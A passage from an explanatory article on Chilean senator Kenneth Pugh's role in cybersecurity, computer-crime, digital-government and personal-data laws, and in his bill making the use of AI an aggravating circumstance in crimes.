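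| 21.719 | Personal data | December 2024 | Motion and message, both from 2017 | Argued for it |

### Three early laws

Law 21.113, which makes October National Cybersecurity Month, is the least substantial of the five and the most likely to be Pugh's own work. The Senate passed the motion unanimously on 30 May 2018, less than three months after he took his seat, according to Mondaq's *Senado Aprobó Proyecto De Ley Que Declara Octubre Como El Mes Nacional*. Mediabanco, a press service, calls him one of the law's *gestores*, or initiators, which does not necessarily mean he wrote it. But cybersecurity was his subject and the bill fell under defence, which one of his committees covered, so he very probably signed it. The law took effect in time for its first October. *Avances y Desfíos Digitales 2024*, a set of slides by Pugh (2024), separates the month's seminars and conferences from its national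 exercises.

Law 21.180 requires government offices to handle their procedures electronically, from application to decision. It also requires them to share data, so citizens do not have to carry certificates from one office to another. This sharing, known as interoperability, became one of Pugh's regular themes. The bill came from President Piñera's government, and nothing shows what Pugh did for it in the Senate.

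Law 21.459, another Piñera bill, replaced a 1993 computer crime law and brought Chile into line with the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty that sets common definitions of cybercrime and helps countries exchange electronic evidence. The offences include breaking into a system, intercepting or damaging data, forging digital records and computer fraud. In April 2020, while Congress was debating the bill, Pugh told the broadcaster T13 that cybercrime had become the crime with the greatest impact. In November 2022 he described the Chilean experience at a regional forum in San José, Costa Rica. He clearly advocated for the law, but there is no evidence that he drafted any of it.

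### The Cybersecurity Framework Law

The plans behind the framework law predate Pugh's Senate career. The Agencia Nacional de Ciberseguridad (ANCI), which the law created, traced them in its first annual review, in December 2025, to a committee of ministries that Bachelet's government set up in 2015 and to the national policy for 2017–2022 that followed. Piñera sent the Senate his bill, *Proyecto de Ley Marco sobre Ciberseguridad e Infraestructura Crítica de la Información* (2022), nine days before he left office.

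The Senate approved the detailed text unanimously on 26 April 2023, as the law firm Carey reported in *Avanza Proyecto de Ley Marco sobre Ciberseguridad* (2023). Both houses approved the final version on 12 December, again unanimously. Bordachar noted in *Avances legislativos sobre ciberseguridad en Chile* (2023) that Chile would be the first country in Latin America and the Caribbean with a national cybersecurity agency. The official gazette published the law on 8 April 2024 (Diario Oficial, *Ley Marco de Ciberseguridad*, 2024). Because the votes were unanimous, the record does little to distinguish one senator's influence from another's.

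The law covers state bodies and private companies, and sets minimum requirements for preventing and containing incidents, as the law firm PPU explains in *Ley Marco de Ciberseguridad* (2024). Providers of "essential services", such as electricity, water, telecommunications, transport, banking and hospitals, must take basic precautions and report serious incidents. The agency designates the providers whose failure would do the most damage as "operators of vital importance". These must also run a security management system, keep continuity plans and appoint a cybersecurity delegate.

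An incident is serious enough to report if it could interrupt an essential service, harm people's health or affect systems that hold personal data. If a hospital finds at 8 a.m. on a Monday that criminals have encrypted its patient records, it must send the agency an early alert within three hours, by 11 a.m. A fuller update with a first assessment of the damage is due within 72 hours, by Thursday morning. If the hospital is an operator of vital importance and the attack has disrupted its care, the update is due by Tuesday morning instead. The final report is due within 15 days of the alert.

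The Chilean law's three-hour deadline for the first warning is short compared with the 24 hours allowed by the European Union's NIS2 directive, which Pugh's slides set beside it. A quick alert lets the agency warn other hospitals before the same attack reaches them, but it also takes time from people who are trying to keep a ward running. ANCI tried to reduce that burden with a form based on an incident's visible effects, which someone without technical training can fill in. Many small municipalities have no specialist to do it.

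The maximum fine is 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 UTM, depending on the seriousness of the breach. These limits double for operators of vital importance, so the highest fine is 40,000 UTM, or about 2.9 billion pesos at December 2026 values.

The duty to report began in March 2025. By December, ANCI's platform had 3,258 registered institutions and had received more than 400 reports. The agency had also cut a preliminary list of 1,712 vital operators to 915, including 413 in digital services, and had begun a second round to add more. It had 44 staff, too few to inspect thousands of organizations, so it depended heavily on them to report honestly. The number of reports does not show whether Chile has become safer, because nobody had collected comparable figures from private companies before.

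### What Pugh argued for

Pugh's best-documented argument is for planning beyond a single government. In 2022 he and Senator Ximena Órdenes presented the cybersecurity part of a national digital strategy, Comisión Desafíos del Futuro's *Chile Digital 2035* (2022). The strategy was to run for 12 years and commit three consecutive governments. A Chilean president serves four years and cannot stand for immediate re-election, so a government has little reason to fund defences that will mostly benefit its successors. In the later slides Pugh nests three kinds of plan, with a yearly plan tied to the budget inside a four-year programme for each government, and that programme inside a 12-year strategy resting on a national political agreement. The agreement is the weak point because no government can bind the next one to a strategy.

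He also promoted the framework law to the people who would have to obey it. In April 2024 he told ADN Radio that everybody had to raise their security standards, starting at the top. Mediabanco reported that he explained the law at a webinar held by the insurance broker Marsh, where the speakers discussed companies' duties and the penalties.

At another event, about the new agency, he spoke as chair of the National Defence Committee (Mediabanco's *Chile necesita más de 28 mil profesionales vinculados a la ciberseguridad*). According to his biographies, he chaired more than one committee, and this is probably the second. The report is undated, so it does not show whether he was chair while the bill was in the Senate.

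It is unknown which clauses he fought for, if any. His slides quote several of the law's principles at length, including two that limit what the authorities can do. One gives everyone the right to protect their systems as they see fit, including with encryption. The other forbids offensive operations in response to an attack. He presents both without comment, though a former director of naval intelligence might be expected to want fewer limits on the state.

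### The data law and its delay

Law 21.719 gives people the right to see, correct, delete and transfer the data that organizations hold about them. It also creates a data protection agency that can impose fines. The previous law, from 1999, had no specialized authority, and people usually had to go to court. Congress based the new law on a senators' motion and a bill from President Bachelet. Both date from 2017, before Pugh joined the Senate, so he cannot have written either, though he supported the aim for years. Sims, Pugh and Lee (2022) called the protection of personal data one of the pillars of a future "Digital Republic" in *Ciberseguridad*.

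The law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026 but almost certainly did not. *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (Marusic, 2026) reports that the agency should have been operating by 1 June at the latest, but that the government had not set it up by August and associations of large companies were calling for a delay. The associations argued that companies could not be certain what the law required without an agency to interpret it.

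A bill to postpone the law, boletín 18.623-07, entered Congress on 1 September (Flisfisch and Vilches, *Novedades Nueva Ley Protección de Datos Personales*, 2026). It proposed a one-year delay. In October the Senate's Constitution Committee unanimously backed the delay and an increase in the agency's governing council from three members to five (Senado de Chile, *Protección de datos personales*, 2026). By 18 November Congress had settled on 15 October 2027 as the new date (24 Horas, *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen*, 2026). The bill was then ready to become law, and the government expected the agency to publish its criteria before the new date (El Mostrador, *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales*, 2026). The president still had to sign and publish it before 1 December. The publication date is unconfirmed, but the government had good reason to meet the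 deadline.

The companies had a fair point about the missing agency, though the text of the law had been available to them for almost two years. Kenneth Daniels, who runs the security company Widefense, told 24 Horas that the extra time would be wasted if companies used it to relax. His company sells protection, so he has a commercial interest in saying this, but the bill does leave the companies' duties unchanged.

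### Making AI an aggravating circumstance

In mid-2023 Pugh introduced a bill (boletín 16.021-07) with senators Luz Ebensperger, Ximena Órdenes, Ximena Rincón and Rodrigo Galilea. The five sponsors, the most that Chile's constitution allows for a Senate motion, included both supporters and opponents of Boric's government. The bill's only article would make committing a crime "through the use or by means of artificial intelligence" the 23rd aggravating circumstance listed in article 12 of the Penal Code.

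An aggravating circumstance increases the sentence for an existing crime rather than creating a new one. For example, if an offence carries between 541 days and three years in prison, one aggravating circumstance, with no mitigating circumstance to offset it, restricts the judge to the upper half of that range, which starts at about two years and three months.

Pugh and colleagues began by describing how quickly AI was advancing. They noted that Costa Rican legislators had presented a bill written by ChatGPT, and that Denmark's prime minister had given a speech partly written by it to warn about disinformation. They also acknowledged AI's benefits, citing a case in which it helped Chilean police arrest a gang of carjackers who posted their robberies on social media. They argued that AI had so many uses that Congress could not yet regulate it as a whole and would probably have to deal with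 each area separately. As a first step, they said, Congress should protect people's rights by deterring criminals.

This reasoning is a better guide to Pugh's views than the article itself. In 2023 he doubted that a general AI law was possible, which puts him close to the Universidad Católica critics of the later government bill. He may have changed his mind once that bill existed. The senators' European example was a poor one. They described a European Parliament vote on 11 May 2023 as being about ChatGPT, but it was a committee vote on the EU's AI law, the kind of general regulation they thought impossible.

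No published criticism of the motion is known, but one could object that Chilean law already covers the conduct. Cloning a voice to swindle a pensioner is already fraud, and Law 21.459 deals with many crimes committed through computers. The senators could answer that their motion concerned the severity of sentences and did not redefine any crimes. That answer works only if using AI makes a crime worse, and AI does not always add to the harm. It does when one person uses it to deceive thousands of victims at once, though courts can already punish repeated offences more heavily.

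The wording makes this problem harder because the senators quoted two definitions of AI in their reasoning but put none in the article. Their everyday examples of AI included software that recommends the best route to a destination. Read literally, the motion would give a burglar a heavier sentence for using a navigation app to get to the house. Limiting the text to AI that deceives the victim or multiplies the damage would have avoided this.

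The motion does not appear to have become law, and there is no sign of a vote on it.

### "Digital trust"

Pugh wanted all these laws to produce what he called "digital trust" (*confianza digital*). In his slides he connects it to a "digital contract", which would give legal certainty to the digital acts of the state, people, companies and networked devices.

An online building permit is an example of what he seems to have meant. The applicant has to prove who they are, and the land registry's computer has to be able to pass data to the municipality's. Years later, a buyer of the house must be able to check that nobody has altered the permit. The server has to survive an attack, and the applicant's personal details should not leak. Among Pugh's laws, the digital transformation law covers the procedure and the exchange of data, the framework law covers the server, the data law covers the personal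 details, and the computer crime law covers break-ins. He also wanted a separate law on interoperability.

The idea helps explain why the laws belong together, but it is less useful as a test of whether they work, because legal certainty differs from trust. An online permit can be legally valid, for example, but people might refuse to use the website because it leaked their data.

Pugh told Radio Duna that e-mail was organizations' weakest point, because an attacker can either break into the server or trick a user, and he wanted the country to form groups of experts. In its first year of reports, ANCI found that passwords, phishing and human error were among the main sources of risk, which supports his point about users.

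Pugh does not mention the Navy in the slides, and he is not known to have traced digital trust to his naval service in any talk. Two details still suggest a possible connection. In 2012 he was already worried about who controlled the Navy's information and source code. The framework law also includes a principle of "damage control", which requires organizations to stop an attack from spreading to other systems. Sailors use the same term for containing fire and flooding. Pugh quotes this principle first among those in the law, but no evidence shows that he was responsible for including it.

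### Recognition abroad

Romania awarded Pugh its National Order of Merit on 12 June 2024, according to the online biography *Kenneth Pugh Olavarría*. The Senate announced the same day that he had received a distinction for his contribution to common cybersecurity strategies, presumably this one. His grade in the order is not recorded. In November 2024 he presented the framework law to the Mexican Senate. Chile's new agency clearly appealed to legislators there, who had no such agency.

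### Leaving the Senate

In 2025 Pugh announced that he would not stand again. "One could stay, but it isn't right," he said, adding that he hoped people would remember him for public policy. He did not explain why staying would not be right. He was legally allowed to run again, because senators have been able to serve two consecutive terms since 2020 and he had served only one.

Re-election would have been harder for Pugh because Chahuán, the running mate whose votes had won him his seat, had been a senator since 2010 and could not run again. It is not known whether this influenced Pugh. His term ended on 11 March 2026, when he was 66.

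Pugh has kept up his interest in cybersecurity since leaving the Senate. The Universidad del Caribe (UNICARIBE) in the Dominican Republic reported that he visited and gave it a copy of *Building Cybersecurity in Chile*, a book by the Future Challenges Committee with contributions from nearly 140 experts. There is no record of him taking a new post or commenting on the Kast government's plans for the AI bill.
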